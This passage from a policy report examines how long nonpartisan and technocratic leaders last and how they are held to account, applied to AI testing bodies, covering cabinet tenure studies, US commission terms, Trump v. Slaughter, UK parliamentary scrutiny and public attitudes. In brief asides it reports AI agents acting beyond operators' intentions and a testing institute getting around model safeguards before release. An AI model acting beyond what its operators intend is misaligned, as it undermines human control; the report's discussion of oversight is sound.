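Full technocrats were about half as likely to leave as party ministers when the president's approval was at 31%, and their risk of leaving was 74% lower at 70% approval. Below about 30%, the study found no detectable advantage. Outsiders, who had neither a party nor expertise, were more than twice as likely to leave as party ministers when the president's approval was at 50%, and 6.5 times as likely when it was at 80%.

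The outsiders' risk of leaving office hardly changed with the president's popularity, but everyone else's fell as popularity rose. Camerlo and Pérez-Liñán think that popular presidents keep the experts behind their successful policies and have less need of personal loyalists, because the whole cabinet is loyal when things are going well. Something else, such as charisma, might make presidents both popular and reluctant to dismiss people. To test this, they used influences on approval that had little to do with ministers, including Argentina's results in the football World Cup and economic growth in China, and the findings barely changed.

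In Brazil and Chile, by contrast, nonpartisan ministers seem to have been safer than party members, even under unpopular presidents. *Ministerial stability during presidential approval crises* (González-Bustamante, 2023) covers both countries from 1990 to 2014. A minister's risk of leaving rose by 135% when presidential approval was low, but nonpartisans lost their posts only about a fifth as often as party members.

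One example is Jaime Mañalich, a nonpartisan health minister who was close to Chile's president, Sebastián Piñera. In 2010 Mañalich faced public pressure because a clinic he had managed gave the president's brother an alcohol test that was allegedly falsified, but he kept his post for the whole four-year term. In June 2020, during his second term, Piñera reshuffled the cabinet partly to protect Mañalich from criticism over the pandemic, but Mañalich resigned nine days later.

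The difference from Argentina may be partly a matter of definition. González-Bustamante's nonpartisans include people from the president's inner circle, and in Argentina too, loyal outsiders were not clearly at a disadvantage while the president was unpopular. But the Chilean evidence is also mixed. Jofré, Navia and Cabezas (2024) examined 340 Chilean cabinet appointments from 1990 to 2022 and found that neither party membership nor technocratic credentials helped ministers last longer. Previous cabinet experience and the type of post did matter, and ministers in less prestigious posts were less likely to lose them.

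In Portugal, independent ministers lasted about as long as other ministers between 1976 and 2015. In *Paths to power and ministers’ durability*, Seixas and Costa compared ministers who came through parliament, a party, public service or none of these. On average, ministers stayed for 644 days, and many left soon after the two-year mark, when reshuffles were common. Independents may have lasted as long as the others because their advantages and disadvantages cancel out. Seixas and Costa suggest that prime ministers can dismiss independents more easily, but also screen them more carefully, so they have less reason to dismiss them.

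The study is too small to rule out a difference. Party ministers' estimated risk of leaving was 26% lower than independents', but the margin of error runs from about 60% lower to almost 50% higher. The study also leaves out three governments that the president set up between 1978 and 1980. Most of their ministers came from public service or were independents, and they lasted 164 days on average, compared with 803 for the others. As in the European data, the nonpartisans who left soonest belonged to short-lived governments.

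A nonpartisan head of an AI body would be most secure if appointed by a stable party government before a disaster forces it to act. The backing of a popular prime minister would also help, but a head whose job depends on that popularity has a reason to avoid embarrassing the prime minister. Visible success also protects experts, but a testing body's best work may be preventing a disaster, which is hard to see. If the government also keeps the body's test results secret, even other politicians will find it hard to tell whether the head deserves to stay.

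### Officials with fixed terms

Heads of independent agencies should depend less on a patron, because the law usually gives them a fixed term. *Disappearing Commissioners* (Feinstein and Zaring, 2024) examines how long 684 members of 11 American commissions actually served from 1914 to 2022. The table shows seven of the commissions.

| Commission | Legal term (years) | Average service (years) | Median service (years) |
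|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 14 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Federal Trade Commission | 7 | 5.4 | 4 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 7 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Federal Election Commission | 6 | 7.7 | 5 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Federal Communications Commission | 5 | 5.9 | 5 |

On nine of the 11 commissions, at least half of the members served less than a full term. Some had joined partway through someone else's unfinished term, but many left early. Feinstein and Zaring report that Devins and Lewis's *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008) found that after a change of president, commissioners from the new president's party left an average of 11 months before their terms ended. Those from the other party left four and a half months early, perhaps to delay the new president's majority.

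Members of these commissions, other than their chairs, have been leaving sooner. Those appointed in the 1980s served an average of 6.0 years, compared with 4.8 years for those appointed in the 2000s and 3.9 for those appointed in the 2010s. The last figure is probably too low because the data exclude people who were still serving in 2022, so they count a member who joined in 2013 and quit in 2015 but not one who joined the same year and stayed. The decline between the 1980s and the 2000s is more reliable.

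Chairs, whose role is closer to that of an AI institute's head, served for about 5.5 years both in the last two decades of the twentieth century and in the first two of the twenty-first. But the study counts anyone who was chair when they left, and many may have spent years as ordinary members first.

The typical commissioner stayed for four years, much longer than most European cabinet ministers. Leaders of an American AI regulator might not last as long. Fixed terms protect officials most clearly when the law also limits the reasons for dismissing them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but the Supreme Court has since allowed presidents to dismiss most such officials at will. Informal restraint was already weakening in 2024, when the political scientist David Lewis said in The Washington Times that "the political handbrake is eroding."

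Members of the Securities and Exchange Commission had the shortest average stay of the 11 groups, and Feinstein and Zaring think the high pay of securities lawyers in the private sector explains why. The gap between private and government pay for AI researchers could have the same effect.

Britain's executive agencies, which carry out government work under a chief executive, offer some evidence on how long outside recruits stay. Petrovsky, James and colleagues (2017), in *What Explains Agency Heads' Length of Tenure*, followed agency heads from 1989 to 2012 and found that those from outside central government were harder to keep. Heads of poorly performing agencies tended to retire early, but a change of governing party had no detectable effect on how long heads stayed. The government could end their contracts for poor performance, but could not openly give a change of governing party as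 the reason. It dismissed Derek Lewis, the head of the Prison Service, in 1995 and had to pay a settlement the following year that recognised the dismissal as wrongful.

### What a short tenure costs a testing body

Some of a testing body's work only becomes useful after several years. For example, it has to run comparable tests on successive generations of models to find out whether they are getting better at cyberattacks. If a new head switches to different tests, the old results may become useless for comparison. Hiring people who can run the tests can also be slow, as it is at the EU's AI Office.

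At the rates in the worked example, a researcher on a four-year contract could expect almost three changes of leader if technocrats ran the body and two if party ministers did. Leadership turnover at the American testing centre has been even faster.

Short stays also affect what leaders do. Feinstein and Zaring argue that commissioners who plan to leave soon have little reason to start writing a rule, which takes nearly a year at the Securities and Exchange Commission and nearly two at the Federal Communications Commission. Bringing a case against a company is quicker and more likely to make headlines. The head of an AI body could similarly choose to stage a striking demonstration of a chatbot's failure rather than spend years making tests more reliable.

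Leaders who don't stay long have less reason to learn the subject. American state legislators who face term limits rely more on staff and lobbyists, and Feinstein and Zaring expect short-serving commissioners to do the same. For an AI oversight body, that could mean relying on the companies it oversees.

There is some direct evidence that turnover does harm. *Does cabinet instability matter* found that Brazilian ministries were less efficient at developing policy when their ministers changed often. Public debt has also grown more slowly under longer-serving finance ministers in Europe. In either case, though, a political crisis could have caused both the changes of minister and the poor results.

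Replacing a leader can also be the right decision. Huber and Martinez-Gallardo note that governments choose ministers without knowing how they will perform, so some dismissals will correct bad appointments. Petrovsky and colleagues add that a head who stays too long may not keep up with changes outside the agency. That could happen quickly in AI, where someone who learned to test models in 2023 would now face very different ones.

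A strong team can make up for some of the turnover at the top, as it seems to have done at Britain's AI Security Institute under an interim director. A testing body that expects to change directors every year or two could put a long-serving deputy in charge of its methods and records, so that a new director would not have to start again.

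## How nonpartisan leaders are held to account

A leader who stays for years has more time to make mistakes, and voters cannot remove one who never stood for election. Bovens defines accountability as requiring somebody who can question an official, judge the answers and impose consequences. Democracies have several ways of doing this, but they developed most of them for ministers. The table shows roughly how far each one applies to unelected leaders, based on practice in the United States, Britain and the EU.

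| Instrument | Minister | Agency head | Unpaid or part-time adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing before appointment | Yes in the US and EU, no in Britain | Some posts | Almost never |
| Parliamentary questions | Yes in Britain and the EU | Only through a minister or commissioner | Only through whoever appointed them |
| Committee hearings | Yes | Yes, often on a minister's behalf | Usually by invitation |
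| Control of the budget | Yes | Yes | Hardly, as there is little to cut |
| Published findings | Partly | Yes, if the agency publishes | Only if the government releases the advice |
| Audit | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Courts | Yes | Yes, if decisions are binding | Almost never |
| Dismissal | Usually at any time | Depends on the law | At any time, with little at stake |

Most of these instruments don't apply to advisers, because advisers don't make decisions. That is reasonable when an adviser has little influence, but one whom the prime minister trusts can have more influence than a minister.

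### Hearings before an appointment

American presidents need the Senate's consent to fill cabinet posts and the top jobs at many agencies, and senators usually question the nominees in public first. If the Senate refuses to vote, the post can remain without a permanent appointee.

Britain has a weaker form of legislative confirmation. Select committees, the groups of MPs that monitor government departments, question candidates for key public posts and give an opinion, but ministers decide whether to appoint them. Gordon Brown's government proposed these hearings in 2007. According to PSA Parliaments (2018), a blog by political scientists, the government and MPs agreed on a list of just over 50 posts, and committees had held almost 100 hearings by 2017.

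Pre-appointment hearings partly replace the screening that parties do for politicians. The candidate has not yet done anything in the post, but a committee can later ask why an official broke a promise.

Several of the most important AI posts have no such hearing. The Senate examines the director of NIST but not the head of the testing centre inside it, so Collin Burns and Chris Fall both took that job and left it without senators questioning them about it. The European Parliament holds hearings for nominees for commissioner, but it had no say over the appointment of the Siemens chairman who now advises the commissioners.

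### Questions from legislators

In parliamentary systems, ministers answer questions on behalf of the agencies they oversee. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the House of Commons on 7 September 2026 that AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend in several incidents over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported such incidents. The head of the institute could not have made that statement to the Commons, because only members of Parliament can speak there.

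Members of the House of Lords also question ministers who sit there. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that a peer pointed out in June that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked whether the government would let the institute delay or prevent such releases. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models.

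Committees can question an agency's head directly, though not always quickly. On the day of Narayan's statement, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained to Henry de Zoete that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for a reply, and was then offered a date when Parliament was in recess. Byrne addressed de Zoete as the institute's director, so de Zoete had apparently taken over from Adam Beaumont, the interim head.

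Elected ministers were easier to reach. Narayan and two other ministers gave evidence to the same inquiry on 8 July (Business and Trade Committee, transcript of *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September, and Narayan (2026) replied within a week.

But a letter is easier to arrange than a meeting, and Narayan's reply contained little beyond a copy of a newspaper article he had written. By convention, British officials also give evidence on their ministers' behalf, so somebody above de Zoete may have caused the delay. The institute appeared on 13 October, at the start of a new inquiry. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), from the renamed Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first,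 followed by four AI companies, and then the institute and senior officials. MPs could therefore compare the institute's account with those of the companies it tests, which is probably more useful than a quick reply.

Committees can question advisers too. In November 2023 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford, then the prime minister's representative for an international AI summit, for its inquiry *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). But it is usually a minister who answers to Parliament for an adviser's conduct. By September 2026 Clifford had accepted a job at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI.

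Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what checks the government had made before letting Clifford keep the post.

### British ministers from outside Parliament

Outside experts who become British ministers usually get a seat in the House of Lords, which they keep for life. The Institute for Government's *Direct ministerial appointments to the House of Lords* counts 64 ministers appointed through the Lords since 1997, 42 of them since 2010. Not all are technocrats, since the total includes former MPs such as David Cameron, who returned as foreign secretary in 2023. The count draws partly on *Putting Goats Amongst the Wolves*, a 2011 study by Ben Yong and Robert Hazell.

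Members of the Lords may not speak in the Commons chamber, so another minister from the same department answers MPs' questions there. Cameron's appointment led MPs to examine this arrangement. The House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Commons scrutiny of Secretaries of State in the House of Lords* (2024) notes that Commons committees cannot formally summon peers either. In practice, peers rarely refuse to appear, and they gave evidence to Commons committees 79 times in the 2021–22 session. But the committee that monitored Cameron's department had only 11 members, so the other 639 MPs could not question him there on behalf of their constituents.

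MPs considered several ways to question secretaries of state who, like Cameron, sat in the House of Lords. A 2010 plan to question them for 45 minutes in a side chamber lapsed because of a general election. The House of Commons Procedure Committee wanted them to answer questions at the bar of the House, the line marking the edge of the Commons chamber. The last person to appear there was a journalist whom MPs reprimanded in 1957. The government objected that the plan would upset the balance between the two houses. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Commons Scrutiny of Secretaries of State in the House of Lords*, the committee's chair replied that the plan would allow ministers to come but would not force them to.

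The committee worried that better questioning might make appointments of ministers who are not MPs more common. If the Commons could question outsiders as easily as MPs, it would have one less reason to want ministers to be MPs. The Public Administration Select Committee's *New checks on appointing outside ministers needed* (2010) had taken a similar view. It accepted that outsiders sometimes make government more effective, but wanted their appointment to remain exceptional and to involve more checks.

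Questioning in the Lords can be tougher in some ways. According to the Institute for Government's *Ministers in the Lords*, a department usually has only one or two ministers there, who must answer for all its work. Tina Stowell, a former Lords minister, said she often faced "the world's leading authority on the topic". The economist Nicholas Stern was among those who questioned Patrick Vallance, a scientist whom Keir Starmer had appointed as a minister, when he gave evidence in March 2026 (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). Peers may be better than most MPs at spotting a poor technical answer, but they are unelected and cannot bring down a government.

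In July Vallance stopped being a minister and became chair of the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, which is meant to increase the use of AI in public services and the economy. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the taskforce reports to Narayan and the country's most senior civil servant, while Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. Vallance no longer answers for a department in the Lords, and because he is still a peer, a Commons committee cannot formally summon him. If the two disagree about AI, MPs can question only Narayan.

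### Unanswered questions in Morocco

The best evidence on whether outside ministers answer parliamentary questions less often than other ministers comes from Morocco, which has an elected parliament and a king who holds most of the power. The king appoints ministers on the prime minister's recommendation, which lets the palace place its own candidates in some ministries.

York (2023), in *Ministries matter*, collected all 27,196 written questions that members of parliament sent to ministers during the 2011–2016 term. Most were about local problems, such as a health centre that needed a doctor. Technocrats ran six of the 32 ministries and received 5,929 of the questions.

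York found that technocrats were about 32 percentage points less likely than party ministers to answer comparable questions. Technocrats might have run ministries that were slower to answer or received harder questions, so York used exact matching. This method compared questions to technocrats only with questions to party ministers that shared features including the year, whether the question was local or critical, the questioner's party, and the ministry's size and political sensitivity. About 93% of questions to technocrats had at least one match.

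Matching can account only for features the researcher has measured, so York also used a change in the cabinet. In mid-2013 the Istiqlal party left the governing coalition after a dispute over consumer subsidies. In the reshuffle that followed, palace-backed technocrats replaced party ministers at the education and interior ministries. York compared those ministries with ones that parties ran throughout.

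| Share of questions answered | Before the reshuffle | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries that passed to technocrats | 59% | 42% | −17 |
| Ministries that stayed with parties | 61% | 70% | +9 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is the first change minus the second:

(42 − 59) − (70 − 61) = −26

The new ministers also took longer to answer questions. Before the reshuffle, the two ministries took 66 days to answer a quarter of their questions, and afterwards they took 389. At the other ministries, the time rose from 91 days to 120.

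York argues that a party minister still has to think about a party with members in parliament, while a technocrat depends only on the palace. The palace gains from a weak parliament, because members who get things done for their voters may become rivals. The new ministers' other decisions fit this explanation. The interior minister withheld election data from his own government for nearly a year. The education minister reversed efforts to teach more in Arabic, which the largest governing party supported.

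Technocrats ignored questions about broader issues just as often as local requests, which counts against the explanation that they care about national policy and find local requests a distraction. Party ministers were somewhat less likely to answer members of their own party, so they do not seem to have been doing favours for colleagues. The gap was widest for questions that were critical or concerned sensitive subjects such as protests, which technocrats were 47 points less likely to answer. This result is the most relevant to AI safety, but it rests on only 395 questions.

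The reshuffle is close to an ideal case for difference-in-differences, because Istiqlal left over subsidies rather than how ministers treated parliament. But the palace influenced which ministries it took back, and may have wanted those two because it planned to run them differently. Only two ministries changed hands, so the true margin of error is probably wider than the published one. York also counted answers without judging their quality.

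The result applies only partly to democracies. The explanation requires a minister who depends on one patron and a patron who wants parliament kept weak. Technocrats in democracies often depend on one patron too, but a prime minister who needs parliament's support has some reason to make ministers answer its questions. A technocratic minister in a parliamentary democracy would probably ignore more questions than a party minister, but by a much smaller margin than in Morocco. An American president does not need the confidence of Congress to stay in office, so the risk of ignored questions may be greater in the United States.

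That estimate is a guess because, according to York, research on nonpartisan ministers in democracies has mostly dealt with their expertise and independence. Researchers could repeat the study wherever parliaments publish questions and the dates of the replies.

### Money, reports, audits and courts

Legislators can cut the budget of a body whose leader ignores them. This is a poor way to punish a body that tests AI models, because a smaller one tests fewer models and the public bears the risk. The threat works better on ministers, who usually want to spend more.

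A testing body's reports let outsiders judge both the AI models and the testers. The peer who asked about Fable and Mythos could do so because the institute's findings were known. When the White House halted the American centre's reports, Congress lost this kind of information, and a committee that knows nothing about a test cannot ask why the testers missed something.

Bodies such as America's Government Accountability Office and the European Court of Auditors check how public money is spent and report to legislators. They could find out whether an AI institute had followed its own rules on conflicts of interest. To judge whether its tests were any good, they would need machine learning experts, and they would have to compete with the institute to hire them.

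Courts can overturn decisions that bind people or companies. When Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from dealing with it, a federal court blocked the move (Wilf-Townsend, 2026, *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*). But a body that only tests models makes few decisions that a court could overturn.

### Dismissal

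Dismissal is the surest way to end a bad leader's power, but if a president can dismiss the head of an AI agency at any time, the head has to please the president. The Commerce Department dropped Burns within days, before he had done anything in the job that Congress or the public could judge.

Removal protection can keep a regulator in office after voters have rejected the regulator's policies. A typical American law lets the president dismiss a protected official only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. None of these grounds covers an honest, hard-working regulator who sets a dangerously loose limit on AI models, so a president elected on a promise of stricter rules would have to wait for the official's term to end. In the meantime, the people most likely to influence the regulator would be those who follow the agency closely, such as legislators on the relevant committee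 and the companies it regulates.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The United States has now largely settled on making agency leaders easy to dismiss. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He said that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, because the Supreme Court had in 1935 upheld the commissioners' legal protection from dismissal without cause.

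The US Supreme Court overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. He argued that voters cannot tell whom to blame when power is divided. He also rejected the idea that protecting officials from dismissal leads to "a promised land of technocratic governance", arguing that protected officials often defer to Congress instead.

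In one version of the chain of delegation, voters can dismiss the president and the president can dismiss officials. Elections are a weak check on AI policy, especially for a president in a second term, who cannot run again. But voters have even less control over commissioners who are protected from dismissal.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues dissented, noting that the Constitution does not specifically mention removing officials and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be different. In a separate case decided the same day, the court upheld the protection of the Reserve's governors because of the institution's history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member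 but not Fed director*, reports that the court found the administration had not given Lisa Cook, the governor Trump tried to fire, a chance to argue her case.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but its reasoning would apply to most regulators. An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for companies, judges cases against them or takes them to court. An AI regulator that could block releases would almost certainly do at least one of these things, so Congress probably cannot protect its head from removal. Wilf-Townsend concludes that the decision rules out one of the most popular ideas for governing AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed an independent body to license AI developers, and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023.

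The leader of a body that only tests models might still qualify for protection from removal. Roberts left open whether every office created by Congress has executive power, and he cited an earlier case that treated investigating and informing as possible ways to help Congress make laws. A testing body that reported to Congress would have the best chance. But it could not stop a dangerous model, so Congress may have to choose between giving an AI body that power and protecting its leader.

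The Congressional Research Service describes other ways Congress could limit a president's control. It could require the Senate's consent for more posts, or a minimum number of commissioners for any decision. It could also require more than a simple majority, so that at least one member from the other party would have to agree. This last option is weaker now that a president can dismiss the other party's members, and Trump had already left the FTC without any Democrats.

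The practical change may be smaller than the legal one. *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook*, an article on a Yale law journal's blog, argues that most independent agencies had been politicised for some time. Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, says that commissioners always faced risks for defying a president and rewards for not doing so. Freedman runs a non-profit that promotes private testing of AI models, so he has a reason to play down the loss of agency independence. But an FTC policy statement on AI gives his view some support. According to Lawfare, the statement closely followed Trump's AI agenda and claimed that federal consumer law could override some state AI laws.

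Tech Policy Press points out that the ruling also ends an informal protection. The law on the Federal Communications Commission never required presidents to have a reason to dismiss its members, but earlier presidents assumed that the members' fixed terms did.

The ruling could matter more for ordinary officials. The court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint, or what happens to civil servants' job security. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the decision could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If so, a president could dismiss both the director who published an unwelcome report and the tester who wrote it.

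### The EU AI Office

The EU never gave its AI regulator the independence that Congress once gave the FTC. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which formally decides whether to fine companies. The office's first director, Lucilla Sioli, was a career official. EU staff rules make it hard to dismiss permanent officials, but the Commission can move senior managers, including the office's director, to other posts.

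No single politician controls the office as an American president controls an agency. The commissioners take major decisions together, and the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from national governments. Members of the European Parliament can question the commissioner in charge and invite the office's director to a committee. The Commission's president can make an individual commissioner resign, but the Parliament can dismiss only the whole Commission, by a two-thirds majority. In 1999 the Commission resigned before the Parliament could dismiss it, after a report on mismanagement that included the allegations against Edith Cresson. The Parliament is unlikely to dismiss the Commission over a badly tested AI model.

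Companies have a stronger remedy when the office is too strict, because they can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine. But when the office is too lenient, there is usually no fine to challenge, and the people put at risk may never learn that it had considered one.

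## What the public thinks of unelected experts in office

Parliaments, auditors and courts can hold an official to account without most of the public hearing about it, but the public has to live with the official's decisions. People may be more willing to put up with a strict rule, or a month's delay to a product they want, if they think the official had the right to decide and understood the subject.

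### Three sources of legitimacy

Legitimacy here means people's acceptance that somebody has the right to decide. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who studied the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from having a say, usually by voting for the people who decide, while output legitimacy comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt, another EU scholar, later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process in between, such as whether officials work openly, treat people fairly and explain themselves.

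An expert who runs an AI testing body starts with little input legitimacy, since voters chose at most the politician who appointed the expert. Experts mainly promise good outcomes, but a testing body's successes are hard to see, so the public has to judge it largely by how it works. Publishing test results is one of the few ways such a body can earn trust, so the halt to the American centre's reports is more damaging.

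Experiments suggest that people care more about whether they like a decision than about how officials reached it. Vittori, Paulis and colleagues (2022), in *Do technocrats boost the acceptance of policy proposals among the citizenry?*, review several of these experiments and add that procedure may matter more to people who dislike the decision. In AI, those might be developers' customers if an oversight body delays a release, or people who live with the risk if it allows one.

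### Choosing between invented ministers

Surveys often ask whether experts should make decisions, but the word "experts" already sounds like praise. *The Lure of Technocrats* (Panel, Paulis and colleagues, 2023) described individual candidates instead. In July 2021, about 9,700 respondents in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom chose which of two invented candidates they preferred as prime minister, then did the same for the ministers of finance, foreign affairs, agriculture and education.

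This is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several traits at random to find out how much each one matters. The candidates differed in their job (member of parliament, minister, scientist, senior civil servant or business executive), party membership, experience in the field, age, gender, parents' social class and main policy aim. They also differed in whether they would follow the majority in parliament, public opinion or their own expertise. All had a doctorate, so people could not prefer the scientists just for their education.

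Because the traits were random, the effect of each one is simple to calculate:

effect = share of candidates with the trait who won − share of candidates without it who won

Experience in the field raised a candidate's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. One candidate in each pair had to win, so experts won roughly 52% of their contests and the others 48%. In an earlier Spanish experiment, which Panel and colleagues cite, the advantage was 30 points. But that experiment's researchers told respondents outright that a candidate was "a renowned expert in economics" or had no experience in it, and they included no candidates without a party. The size of the public's preference for experts evidently depends a good deal on how researchers describe them.

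Respondents' choice of specialised ministers depended most on whether they agreed with the candidate's policies. Those who wanted higher taxes on large incomes preferred a finance minister who wanted them too, whatever the candidate's background. Expertise mattered more when both candidates had the same policy aim. The same may be true of AI testing, because nearly everyone wants testers to find dangerous flaws, though people disagree about how long to delay a model that has one.

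Party membership reduced support for candidates in France, Italy, Poland and Spain, but made no clear difference in Germany or the UK. Professors did better than members of parliament in Italy, Poland and Spain, but had no reliable advantage in the other three countries. Past experience of technocrats doesn't explain the difference between countries, because French and Spanish governments had appointed them about equally often.

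Small advantages add up to a large gap between candidates. The most popular kind of specialised minister was a 40-year-old woman from a working-class family who was a professor in the relevant field, belonged to no party and would follow public opinion. She would win about 66.5% of her contests, compared with 34.5% for a 65-year-old upper-class man who sat in parliament for a party, knew little about the field and would follow the parliamentary majority.

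The minister respondents liked most would do what the public wanted rather than what she thought best, so she is not quite a technocrat. Respondents in France, Germany and the UK preferred ministers who followed the public's wishes to ones who relied on their own expertise, while those in Italy, Poland and Spain mostly had no clear preference. People seem to prefer experts who are independent of parties and parliaments to experts who are independent of the public.

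### Whether experts make policies easier to accept

A popular minister helps a government only if people also accept the minister's policies. Vittori and his colleagues tested this in Italy while Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, was prime minister. Draghi's cabinet contained seven technocrats and 15 party ministers, and parties from left to right supported it, so respondents could believe that a proposal came from either a technocrat or a party leader.

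In one experiment, 5,003 Italians rated five proposals from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour). The name attached to each proposal varied at random.

| Proposal | Average rating if from a technocratic minister | Average ratings if from party leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Less bureaucracy and better online public services | 8.0 | 6.9 to 7.5 |
| Lower taxes for the self-employed | 6.6 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
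| Higher taxes on the rich | 6.8 | 6.3 to 6.4 |
| Tighter entry rules for asylum seekers | 6.1 | 5.5 to 5.9 |
| Easier citizenship for immigrants born in Italy | 6.0 | 5.7 to 5.8 |

Overall, a technocrat's name raised a proposal's rating by about half a point, almost entirely among people who would normally oppose the proposal. Vittori and colleagues estimate that it raised the rating of right-wing proposals by about 1.3 points for someone at 2 on the left–right scale, on the left, but made almost no difference for someone at 8, on the right. The pattern reversed for left-wing proposals, with a technocrat's name raising the rating by about 0.75 points for someone at 8.

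A government could appoint an expert to win over opponents of a strict AI rule, who might otherwise see the rule as the other side's policy. It could just as easily appoint one to make a lax rule look respectable.

The experiment compared real people, so some of the difference may be due to their reputations. The technocrats were ministers, while the politicians were party leaders, who attract more hostility. Italians also had long experience of technocratic governments, so it is unclear whether a technocrat's name would help as much in Britain or Germany.

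An Austrian experiment suggests how hostility to parties affects judgements of competence. In *Why do people like technocrats?*, Marlier, Kaltenegger and Ennser-Jedenastik (2024) asked 3,072 people in October 2022 to assess new ministers of economic affairs and education. They randomly described each minister as a member of the conservative People's Party or as having no party. They also varied whether the minister had been an office clerk or had relevant experience as a company's managing director or a school head.

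Relevant experience raised ministers' perceived expertise by 1.4 to 2.7 points on an 11-point scale. Belonging to the party lowered it by 0.2 to 0.4 points for ministers with the same career, but not among people who were likely to vote for the party. But respondents expected ministers who belonged to a party to win more support for their reforms from the governing parties and the states, by 0.26 points for economic affairs and 0.41 for education. Voters share the view that party politicians are better at getting things done in government, though the differences are small.

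### Why stated support can mislead

The European Values Study, a large international survey, has asked whether "having experts, not government, make decisions" as they think best would be a good way to run the country. In *Technocratic attitudes*, Bertsou and Pastorella (2016) analysed the answers of 26,227 people in 27 EU countries in 2008 and found that support was highest in Central and Eastern Europe. In a 2016 summary of this work, they reported that 83% of Poles and 84% of Romanians were in favour in 2015, as were more than half of Americans.

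Most people who tell an interviewer that experts should decide do not hold a consistent set of technocratic views. University of St. Gallen's *Technocratic attitudes in Europe and the US* (2025) summarises a study in which Bertsou surveyed more than 10,000 people in ten countries in December 2020, looking for those who combined a wish for scientific expertise in politics with elitism, dislike of parties and little liking for populism. Only 15.2% fitted this description. The share was 21.5% in Poland, 17% in Romania and 11.5% in the US. The surveys differ in year and method, but that can hardly explain the gap of more than 60 points in Poland between support for decisions by experts and the full set of technocratic views.

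Some people who favour rule by experts are mainly rejecting the politicians they have. In the 2008 data, people with a strong belief in democracy had about half the odds of favouring rule by experts. Halving the odds would lower support in a group from 60% to about 43%. Trust in the national government, parliament and parties reduced support slightly more. People in formerly communist countries had more than twice the odds of favouring experts, and older people there were no keener than younger ones. Bertsou and Pastorella therefore doubt that nostalgia for communism explains the difference, and suggest that it stems from the experience of one-party rule and the weak parties that followed. Living under a technocratic government had no detectable effect on support.

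Distrust also seems to matter outside Europe. Vittori and Paulis (2024), in *Experts replacing governments?*, used data from 58 countries and found that many people in both democracies and autocracies like the idea of experts replacing politicians. Low trust and little interest in politics were again linked to this preference.

But in the Italian experiment, technocrats raised support for proposals about equally among people who did and did not trust political institutions. Distrust may explain why people want experts to replace politicians, but not why they support an expert's proposal.

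People may also want experts to help rather than rule. Panel and colleagues describe an experiment by Bertsou in six European countries. Support for independent experts was strongest when they designed or carried out a policy and weaker when they made the decision, and it was stronger on technical issues than on moral ones. In Spain, Ganuza and Font found that most people wanted experts to have a bigger role but did not want them to replace elected governments. Supporters of expert AI bodies usually propose a similar division of work.

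Some people prefer an expert to a politician without liking the expert. For *Which political outsiders do Europeans prefer as ministers?*, Rojon, Pilet and colleagues (2023) had about 24,000 people in 15 countries rate possible ministers from 0 to 10. Of those who preferred an outsider to a politician, between 10% and 16% rated the outsider below 5.

Governments that appoint technocrats may hope to become more popular. Vittori and his colleagues cite a study by Merler that found Italians became more satisfied with democracy when Mario Monti's government took over in 2011. But Monti replaced a prime minister during a debt crisis, so people may simply have been relieved. *To Appoint or Not to Appoint Technocrat Ministers?*, by Bohigues and Rodríguez Teruel, aims to test whether technocrats make governments more popular, using approval ratings and cabinet data from more than 20 European countries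 between 1994 and 2024. The abstract gives no result, so the effect on popularity remains an open question. The paper counts everyone from outside the governing parties as a technocrat, including people without expertise. Its analysis will also have to account for governments that appoint technocrats because they are already unpopular.

### Whom people trust to govern AI

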